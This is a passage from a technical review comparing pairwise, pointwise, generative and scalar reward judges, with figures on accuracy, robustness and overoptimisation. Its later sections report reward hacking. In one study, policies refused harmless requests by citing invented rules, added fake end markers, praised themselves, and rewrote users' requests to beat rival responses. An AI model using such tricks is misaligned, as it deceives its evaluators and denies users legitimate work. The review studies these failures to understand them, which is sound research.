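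Online DPO can use a single pair per prompt, which needs only one comparison. The update takes little compute but depends heavily on which pair the policy samples. Training makes y₄ more likely if it is paired with y₂, but less likely if it is paired with y₃. These effects should partly cancel out over many prompts. The loss also doesn't account for how much better the winner is, so a narrow preference counts as much as an obvious one.

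### The case for scoring responses one at a time

All these methods assume that comparing responses gives more useful information than scoring them separately. Landesberg (2026) found evidence for and against this assumption in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The study measures "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves when selecting a response. Recovery is 0% if the judge does no better than chance and 100% if it always picks the best response.

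Scoring responses separately produced many ties. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two responses to the same prompt the same score about two thirds of the time. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the responses directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%.

But when the judge had to pick the best of four responses, comparing all six pairs did worse than scoring each response once:

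| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, scored separately | Recovery, all six pairs | Recovery, four of the six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. When separate scores would have tied, a weak judge that has to pick a winner may make more mistakes. But these samples are small, and both judges did better with four pairs than with all six, which suggests a lot of noise. GPT-5's separate scores recovered only 21.0% on the study's main set of 5,000 prompts, so the 40 prompts can't be typical. In a larger test on 3,741 prompts, with mostly incomplete pairwise data, comparisons recovered 51.3% and separate scores 20.7%.

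Landesberg tested only selection and did not train any policies, but one finding matters for GRPO. When GPT-5 scored each response separately, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, since some get better answers than others. GRPO removes those differences when it subtracts the group mean, so a judge can look accurate on a whole dataset and still give the policy weak guidance.

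In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue for scoring images separately in image generation and editing. Their judge writes a list of criteria for each request and image, checks each one, and then scores the image alone. They use pairwise preferences only to train the judge. When they rewarded it according to a Bradley–Terry formula, its scores moved towards the ends of the scale, because a wider gap between the two images' scores always earned more, even after the order was correct. *IRPM* had a similar problem with text. Bai and colleagues therefore give a fixed reward once a score is far enough from the other image's average, so widening the gap further earns nothing more.

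The resulting judge improved every image generator trained with it. For example, FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.66 to 0.73 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions. The judge also kept giving different scores to different images, which GRPO needs. After 300 training steps, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 15%, compared with 51% for an older judge that also scores images separately. This partly answers Yang and colleagues' concern that scores given separately become too similar as the policy improves.

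Bai and colleagues did not train an image generator with a pairwise judge, so their results show that scoring responses separately can work well, but not that it works better than comparing them. Their accuracy figures for judges that score separately also leave out ties, the main weakness that Landesberg found. But ties can be useful. If all the responses in a group are equally good, equal scores leave the policy unchanged, while a judge that must always choose a winner makes GRPO train on noise.

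## Whether comparing judges generalise better than scalar reward models

The claim that comparing judges generalise better can mean that they pick the better response more often on unfamiliar data, that policies trained with them improve more, or that they need fewer human labels. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. For example, POLAR's pre-training improved policies but did not improve the larger judge's accuracy on preference data.

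### Generative judges away from their training data

Much of the early case for generative judges came from Mahan and colleagues, who trained several judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 2024. On UltraFeedback, the training dataset, the best generative judges only matched the scalar model. On RewardBench, which comes from other sources, the judge that reasoned first scored 81.9%, the judge that gave its verdict immediately scored 78.9%, and the scalar model scored lower than both. But the reasoning judge's score is a majority vote over 32 samples, and voting added 3.8 points, so a single sample would score about 78%, no better than an immediate verdict.

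The judges' results differed much more after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, coding and logic problems. The scalar model scored about 94% on held-out UltraInteract pairs but below 50% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, so it had presumably learned cues that favoured the wrong response on new problems. The reasoning judge scored 90.2% and 87.2% on the same two tests. Neither generating text nor comparing responses was enough by itself. The immediate judge, which generates text, scored 70.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, below the 76.6% that the same language model reached with only a prompt. PairRM, which reads both responses together but writes nothing, also transferred poorly.

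Training a generative judge can damage the judging ability it started with. In another experiment, Mahan and colleagues trained a judge on reasoning from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained it for two more rounds on its own reasoning. Accuracy on UltraFeedback stayed near 70% throughout, but accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.1% to 68.8% and then to 63.4%, a drop that testing only on familiar data would have missed.

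Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 with pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset. These are their results for judges built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Judge | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Scalar, regularised | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative, immediate verdict | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
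| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The plain scalar model scored 2.5 points higher than the plain generative judge on familiar data but 5.9 points lower on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scalar model overfits because the ranking loss gives it a very strong signal, while the generative judge has the harder task of handling an instruction and two responses in one text. GRAM, which adds a training stage on unlabelled pairs, outscored the plain scalar model on all three tests but scored 2.3 points lower than the regularised scalar model on familiar data.

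The regularised scalar model keeps training on text generation while it learns to score. This cut the plain generative judge's lead from 5.9 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 4.3 to 0.6 on HHH-Alignment. Part of the generative advantage may therefore come from preserving what the language model had already learned, which a scalar model can also do to some extent. The method is not reliable, though. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it made the scalar judge worse on all three tests.

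GRAM's own lead is harder to attribute to its format, because GRAM first trains on unlabelled data. A scalar model could do the same, but the table doesn't include one that did.

### Diverse preferences, altered text and long inputs

*RMGAP* tests whether a judge adapts to what a particular user wants, whereas most benchmarks assume that one response is better for everyone. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, each with its own prompt that makes it the best choice. In one item, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting court documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

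The strongest scalar model and the strongest generative judge performed almost equally on this benchmark, each judging about 70% of pairs correctly. Each picked the best of four responses about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy varied much more within each type than between these two. Scalar models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 50.0% to 70.0% on pairs.

A generative judge's accuracy also depended heavily on how it produced its score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better response in 66.8% of pairs when it judged each response separately, using the probability of calling it good as the score, but in only 58.2% when it ranked all four together. Grading each response from 1 to 10 gave 43.8%, but the benchmark counts ties as errors.

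*RMGAP* also checks whether a judge ranks the responses the same way when the request is reworded. Written rankings did very badly on this measure. However, the software shuffles the responses before the judge ranks them, so position bias can change a ranking even when the rewording has no effect. The generative judges were also prompted general-purpose models, not models trained for judging such as GRAM, so their results are weak evidence of what such training can achieve.

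Zang and colleagues tested 26 judges on chat examples that they had altered in ten ways. Five of the changes were to the prompt, such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five were to the responses, such as swapping in synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating the text. They measured how much each judge's confidence in the better response fell.

In the published results, 22 of the 26 judges had a statistically significant drop in performance under at least one change. Three of the four exceptions were scalar models with 27 to 34 billion parameters. All three generative judges had significant drops, including two with at least 70 billion parameters. Scalar models can evidently be robust, and size alone isn't enough to make a generative judge robust.

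Two of the judges are based on Qwen3-8B, which allows a closer comparison. The scalar judge's confidence fell significantly under two changes, synonyms and translation, by an average of 0.35 and 0.44 standard deviations. The generative judge's confidence fell significantly under five changes, but never by an average of more than 0.21 standard deviations. Its prompt included instructions to ignore style, formatting, length and language, which may be why the drops were small. Scalar models normally receive no such instructions, so the ability to use them is a practical advantage of generative judges.

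Robustness also seems to matter for training. Zang and colleagues took five of the more robust judges and five of the more fragile ones, and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one under altered conditions. GPT-5 then compared each judge's two policies on 100 prompts. The more fragile the judge, the worse the policy from the altered conditions did against the clean one, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing judges from both extremes tends to strengthen such a correlation, so it would probably be weaker across all 26 judges.

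Long inputs also make generative judges less accurate. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four generative judges on pairs of responses to questions about a long text. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, one 70-billion-parameter judge was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, the accuracy of all four judges fell below 50%.

The judges could score below 50% without preferring the worse response, because they often failed to give a verdict in the required format and sometimes wrote an explanation that contradicted the verdict. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, which is almost impossible by guessing. A scalar model can't fail this way because it always returns a number, although the number may be wrong.

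Tang and colleagues trained a judge built from Qwen3-8B on long examples, which raised its score from 31.3% to 43.9% on their full benchmark. The benchmark includes ranking several responses as well as choosing between two. The trained judge beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 40.9%, but random choice would score 37.5%, so judging long material was still largely unsolved for the models tested.

### POLAR's accuracy on human preferences

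Dou and colleagues tested POLAR mainly on RMB, a benchmark with 3,162 questions and several ranked responses to each. As before, the task is to prefer the second-best response to the third, with the best as a reference. They compared POLAR with five scalar models, which normally score responses without a reference. Dou and colleagues also tried adding the reference to these models' prompts and reported whichever setting worked better.

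The 7-billion-parameter POLAR scored 81.0% on science and technology (STEM) questions, against 54.8% for the scalar model the paper counts as the best. Another scalar model, InternLM2-20B, reached 60.7% when its prompt included the reference, which would cut POLAR's lead from about 26 points to about 20.

The developers also trained judges on the same labels without POLAR's pre-training, and trained ordinary scalar reward models, which use neither the pre-training nor the references.

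| 7-billion-parameter judge | All questions | STEM | Creative writing | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 76.3% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| No pre-training | 76.5% | 77.4% | 86.8% | 78.4% |
| No pre-training or references | 70.8% | 54.8% | 65.8% | 74.0% |

References account for most of the STEM lead. Adding them raised accuracy by 22.6 points, while pre-training added another 3.6. Even the embedding model mentioned earlier scored 72.9% on these questions by measuring only similarity to the reference.

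Across all questions, pre-training did not change the larger judge's accuracy, and it raised the 1.8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.0%. These results weakly support the claim that POLAR can predict preferences on unfamiliar data because it has learned to recognise authorship.

The smaller POLAR's lead over existing scalar models was also narrower overall than in its best categories. It averaged 74.0%, against 72.4% for Skywork-Reward-27B, which is 15 times its size. A plain average of the twelve categories would give POLAR 74.8% and Skywork 66.5%, so the reported averages evidently give more weight to categories with more questions, and POLAR's large leads must be mostly in small categories. On harmlessness, Skywork was ahead by 75.9% to 74.2%.

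Some of the leads mean little. In the reasoning category, POLAR scored 69.2% and the Skywork model 53.9%, but nearly every score in that row is a multiple of one thirteenth. If the category has only 13 questions, POLAR's lead is two questions. Before fine-tuning, POLAR scored 92.3% on the same category, which would be 12 out of 13. The drop is more likely due to chance than to fine-tuning making POLAR much worse at reasoning.

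### Better policies after training

A judge's accuracy on labelled pairs only indirectly indicates how well it trains a policy. *RRC* trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same labels. The generative judge produced a much better policy than the scalar model only when the reward counted a response's wins over other responses.

Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO and tested them on 20 benchmarks. The table compares POLAR with WorldPM-72B, which gave every policy the best average score of the five scalar models.

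| Policy | Before training | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR led with all four policies, even at 1.8 billion parameters. The larger version beat WorldPM by 6.7 points with Llama, the result the paper highlights, but by only 2.1 to 3.3 points with the other three policies.

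Nearly 60% of Llama's total gain came from three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. Language models score the answers on these benchmarks, and they may favour a style that POLAR's references also encourage. The average also mixes scales. AlignBench and MT-Bench are scored out of 10, so even a large improvement on either barely changes the average.

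The gain extended beyond chat. On the 13 tests of coding, reasoning, maths and knowledge, most of which have definite answers, Llama improved by an average of 4.6 points with POLAR and 1.2 with WorldPM. The results varied widely between tests. Scores rose by 21 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but fell by 10 on MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories.

### Dividing the credit

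POLAR differs from the scalar models in its training labels, its references and its pre-training. Its developers trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct with different versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge to separate the effects of these differences. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the policy learns to imitate the references.

| How InternLM3-8B-Instruct was trained | Average over 20 benchmarks |
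|---|---|
| No further training | 56.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 56.44 |
| PPO, scalar judge trained on POLAR's labels | 59.73 |
| PPO, judge with references but no pre-training | 60.76 |
| PPO, full POLAR | 63.18 |

An ordinary scalar judge with the same labels accounted for 3.2 points of the total 6.7-point gain, references added 1.0, and pre-training added 2.4. With the 1.8-billion-parameter judge, the three steps added 1.1, 1.9 and 3.2 points respectively. Pre-training therefore improved the policy at both judge sizes, even though it did not change the larger judge's preference accuracy.

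Pre-training helped mostly on open-ended tasks. With the larger judge, it raised scores by an average of 5.9 points on the seven chat and instruction-following benchmarks and by only 0.6 on the 13 others. With the smaller judge, the gains were 6.4 and 1.4. This could be useful, because open-ended tasks are where developers most need a learned judge. But on those tasks it is also hardest to tell better answers from answers that a language model rates highly.

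Copying the style of GPT-4o and the other models that wrote the references probably does not fully explain POLAR's gains, because supervised fine-tuning should then have produced similar ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised InternLM3's AlpacaEval score by 5.6 points, compared with 16.9 for POLAR, and lowered its scores on WildBench by 7.9 points and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 9.3. The difference may be partly because reinforcement learning improves answers the policy can already produce, while imitation trains it to reproduce another model's text word for word.

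Comparing POLAR with existing scalar models is less fair, because POLAR had a strong model's answer to every training prompt. The scalar models could be given the same answers in their prompts, but they had not learned to use them and consistently trained better policies without them. A fairer comparison is with the judge that had reference answers but no pre-training, which POLAR beat by 2.4 points.

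However, that comparison used only InternLM3, which is closely related to many models in POLAR's pre-training pool, so the benefit may be smaller for an unrelated policy. The experiments also did not include a generative judge that compared each response with the same reference. A capable language model might use the reference just as well without POLAR's compute-intensive pre-training.

POLAR's developers produced all of these results. An independent test that used different references and had people evaluate the chat answers would be better evidence on this question than another benchmark score.

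### Fewer labels

Wang and colleagues measured how much labelled data could be saved by adapting GRAM to judge summaries. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM scored 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of a judge trained on all 92,000 pairs. But GRAM had already learned from a much larger set of general preference labels. That set appears to have included summaries, so the task was not entirely new.

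The experiment with 5,000 labelled pairs described earlier used no other labels. Training first on varied unlabelled responses raised accuracy from 56.5% to 71.6%. Unlabelled responses can therefore replace some human labels, but the general labels probably also contributed to the higher score with only 3,000 labels.

The evidence for POLAR is less direct, because the reward models trained on more labels also differ from it in size, architecture and kind of data. A better test would compare judges with and without pre-training after fine-tuning both on progressively fewer labels. The ablation by Dou and colleagues keeps the number of labels fixed, and at that number pre-training did not make the larger judge more accurate.

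The ablation also suggests that the labels were unusually useful. InternLM3 scored 59.73 with the ordinary 7-billion-parameter scalar judge trained on them, but only 58.09 with InternLM2-20B, a scalar model trained on more than 2.4 million pairs. Much of the gain that the paper credits to pre-training may have come from using a small set of labels that closely matched the PPO prompts.

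## What happens when a policy is optimised against a fixed judge

Most of the results so far describe a policy at the end of a training run whose length the developers chose. Training for longer against a fixed judge usually leads to overoptimisation, where the judge's scores keep rising while the quality of the responses levels off or falls.

To see what happens when a policy is optimised against a fixed judge, researchers need a measure of quality other than that judge's own score. Many experiments use a gold judge, a stronger model that stands in for costly human ratings. The gold judge labels the data for training a smaller judge, which supplies the policy's rewards. The gold judge also rates the policy, but its ratings are not used as rewards.

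### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this kind at OpenAI. Their gold judge was a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller scalar judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, and used each one to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The smaller judge's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. A simple formula fits the gold score:

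$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the judge's faults reduce it. (This β is not the KL penalty's coefficient.) The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times as large. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and two made-up values of β.

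| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.46 |
| 60 | 1.40 | 2.99 |
| 106 | 0.69 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 150 | −0.03 | 3.04 |

Larger judges had a lower β and nearly the same α, so they gave similar results early on but let the policy go further before quality fell. For best-of-N selection, the formula was d(α − βd). The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

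Random error in the judge explains only part of the curve. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise with the same variance. Each extra point of score then adds half a point of quality on average, so the policy improves more slowly than its score but never gets worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

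More training data also delayed the fall, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this model, σ is the spread of quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats training as picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can't support choosing among more than 2M, however far the policy moves.

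If p is 1, a thousand comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6 and a million support about 14.5, so a thousand times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 38%. The same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and scalar judges of up to 4 billion parameters very well. But these experiments used best-of-N selection and direct reweighting of responses, and reinforcement learning may behave differently.

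Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could actively manipulate a judge, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

### Policies that deceive the gold judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with generative judges and an 8-billion-parameter policy. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores.

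Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned before scoring. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's. The GRPO stage mostly fixed formatting failures, such as endless repetition.

Each judge then trained up to three policies with GRPO: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge rated the policies on 1,000 prompts held out from training.

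Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's ratings of them fell. The gold judge's ratings of policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to get high scores from the gold judge by refusing harmless requests. In one case, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing an invented rule that banned such requests. It then added text made to look as if the response had already ended, followed by praise for its own refusal. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the response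 a high score. The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 responses they inspected.

The judges' instructions already warned about responses crafted to win high scores. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a fixed baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. The other two policies scored lower, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

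The reasoning judges differed in how they were built, and one non-reasoning judge had extra help. The table shows agreement with the gold judge on fixed data, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies, as the gold judge rated them |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| No reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
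| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the last two rows |
| Reasoning, 4B, full training | 85.9 | Very high |
| Reasoning, 8B, about 980 tokens, full training | 89.3 | Very high |

The gold judge had written a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. These rubrics gave the 14-billion-parameter judge the best agreement in the table, but they did not stop the hacking. Longer reasoning helped, at least by the gold judge's ratings. The judge that wrote only 43 tokens before its score gave high rewards sooner than the one that wrote 200, and the policies trained against it hacked it more severely.

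A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed data poorly predicted the gold ratings of policies trained against it. The fully trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet its policies received far higher gold ratings.

### Pairwise judges

All the judges in the table score one response at a time. Liu and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges, one with reasoning and one without. The judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge 90.0% of the time, and the one with reasoning 94.8%. Each response's reward was its win rate within its group. Policy training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so they tried only Llama-3.1-8B as the policy.

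Comparing responses didn't prevent the problem. The non-reasoning pairwise judge led to severe reward hacking, and the reasoning one produced an even more successful deceiver. These are the scores on Arena-Hard-V2, with o3, then a leading OpenAI model, for comparison:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative writing, no style correction | Hard prompts, no style correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
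| Llama, pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| Llama, pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 80.8% |

The pairwise policy also used fake end markers, praised itself, and rewrote the user's request to add specific requirements that its own response met and a rival's probably would not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine requirements and mark the other response down for missing them.

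Because the judge compares two responses, this exploit can lower the rival's standing as well as raise the policy's own. That may be why the pairwise policy did so much better on hard prompts, since Arena-Hard also compares responses in pairs. However, the pairwise policy's training judge was twice as large as the pointwise one, so the judge's size may explain the difference instead.

### When the more accurate judge is the worse teacher

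Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a different ranking of reasoning and non-reasoning judges. They studied creative writing. Their gold judge was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story with more votes, which it did for 79% of held-out pairs.

The gold judge labelled about 22,000 pairs for training smaller Qwen3 judges. Answer-only judges learned the verdicts by supervised fine-tuning, while reasoning judges learned with GRPO, which rewarded only correct verdicts. On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

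The judges then provided the preferences for training policies with online DPO, comparing two new stories for each prompt in both orders. Policies trained with answer-only judges reached higher peak Elo ratings in seven of eight settings. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
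| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals exclude zero in five settings, but they reflect only the sampling of comparisons. Each setting had one training run per type of judge, so another run could produce numbers outside these intervals.

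By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had also fallen further from their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reasoning judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two scales are separate, but ratings that move in opposite directions like this are typical of overoptimisation.

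Even among reasoning judges, the more accurate judge does not always produce the better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge during its training and used each one to train a policy. The version from step 250 was right 79.2% of the time on fixed data and produced a better policy than the version from step 300, which was right 82.3% of the time. This is one comparison without an error estimate, so it does not show how often this happens.

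### Accuracy and value as a reward

One explanation is that accuracy measures how many mistakes a judge makes, but not whether they favour the same kind of response. Suppose one judge gets 200 of 1,000 pairs wrong at random. Its mistakes push the policy in many directions and largely cancel out, so training is slower but still improves the policy. Another judge gets only 50 wrong, but all 50 mistakes favour a response that cites an invented rule. This judge is more accurate on the benchmark, yet it consistently rewards citing invented rules. As the policy learns to do this, such responses make up more of the pairs, and the judge's accuracy on the policy's responses falls.

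Raychev and colleagues make the same point with the DPO loss. How much a reversed label changes the update depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can train very different policies. In their set-up, the judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, because the software drops a pair when the judge's verdicts in the two presentation orders cancel out.

A benchmark whose responses come from other models can't measure what happens when a policy is optimised against a judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on such a benchmark may be misleading, because during training the judge scores only the current policy's responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy across 113 reward models strongly predicted their success at best-of-N selection, but that success in RLHF also depended on whether the judge and the policy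 came from the same model lineage. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged, so its responses stay closer to what a benchmark can test.

### Larger judges and KL penalties

Making the judge larger helped in every study but did not reliably prevent hacking. Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1,467 points over its five best snapshots with an answer-only judge of its own size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Doubling the size of the policy while keeping the smallest judge raised the score only slightly more, to 1,645. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

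These figures all depend on a gold judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) avoided needing one by using GSM8K maths problems, which have known answers. The judges could not see these answers and classified each solution as correct or incorrect without written reasoning. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps of GRPO.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
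|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were much harder to fool. But judges of similar size from other families did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so parameter count alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge. Even the best judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

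The early rise in Gao and colleagues' curve was also missing here. Accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. The task may have been too hard for the smaller policy to learn in so few steps, since rewarding correct answers directly brought no clear gain either. Direct rewards did raise the accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters by 5.4 points, so for that policy the missing rise was due to the judges.

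A KL penalty is the standard defence, but it did little in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the run early. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge every time.

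In Raychev and colleagues' runs, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at the strongest penalty, 0.1, to 1,122 at the weakest, 0.002, though not at every step in between. Policies under the strongest penalty had moved much less and had probably not come near the peak of the curve. A penalty seems to control only how far a policy gets along the curve, so its best setting depends on where the peak is, and developers can't see that from the judge's own scores.

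### Why the two studies disagree

Policies trained against reasoning judges got higher gold ratings than those trained against non-reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' study, but usually lower ones in Raychev and colleagues'. Much of this difference probably comes from how the judges learned to reason. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. Liu and colleagues tested a similar method, GRPO without first training the judge to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The resulting judges agreed with the gold judge fairly well, but policies learned to exploit them just as they exploited non-reasoning judges.

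Training a judge on verdicts alone can reinforce poor reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that under such training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. In the same study, a policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0% on Arena-Hard creative writing, compared with 69.1% when the judge was also rewarded for human-like reasons. The second judge was more accurate too, so better reasons may not explain the whole gain. Both scores also come from the benchmark that Liu and colleagues' policy deceived.

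Raychev and colleagues could not have copied the successful recipe exactly, because their gold judge gives verdicts with no reasoning to imitate. They tried training a 4-billion-parameter judge on reasoning from an ordinary Qwen3-32B instead. It reached only 64.7% accuracy, against 83.2% with GRPO, and they chose GRPO for the judges in the main experiments.

This explains why Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges did poorly, but not why their answer-only judges did better, since Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges also failed. Training length may matter. Raychev and colleagues' main runs lasted about 460 steps, and some of their answer-only policies were still near their best at the end, so longer runs might have shown a collapse. The studies also differ in task, training algorithm and gold judge, so no single difference can explain all of the disagreement between their results.

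Another possibility is that each gold judge gave higher scores to policies trained with judges similar to it. Liu and colleagues' gold judge produces reasoning, which the successful judges had learned to copy. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gives only an answer, as did their successful judges, which came from the same model family and were trained by the same method. A judge that closely resembles the gold judge probably shares more of its errors, so a policy that learns to exploit one judge's errors will tend to score well with the other. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this concern about their own results but did not test it.

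### When the gold judge can be fooled

A gold judge can reveal only the exploits that do not also work on it. When its ratings collapse while the training judge's scores rise, something has clearly gone wrong, so the finding that policies hacked every non-reasoning judge is fairly secure. High gold ratings are much weaker evidence that a policy is good, since in Liu and colleagues' study they came from a policy that refused to do what users asked.

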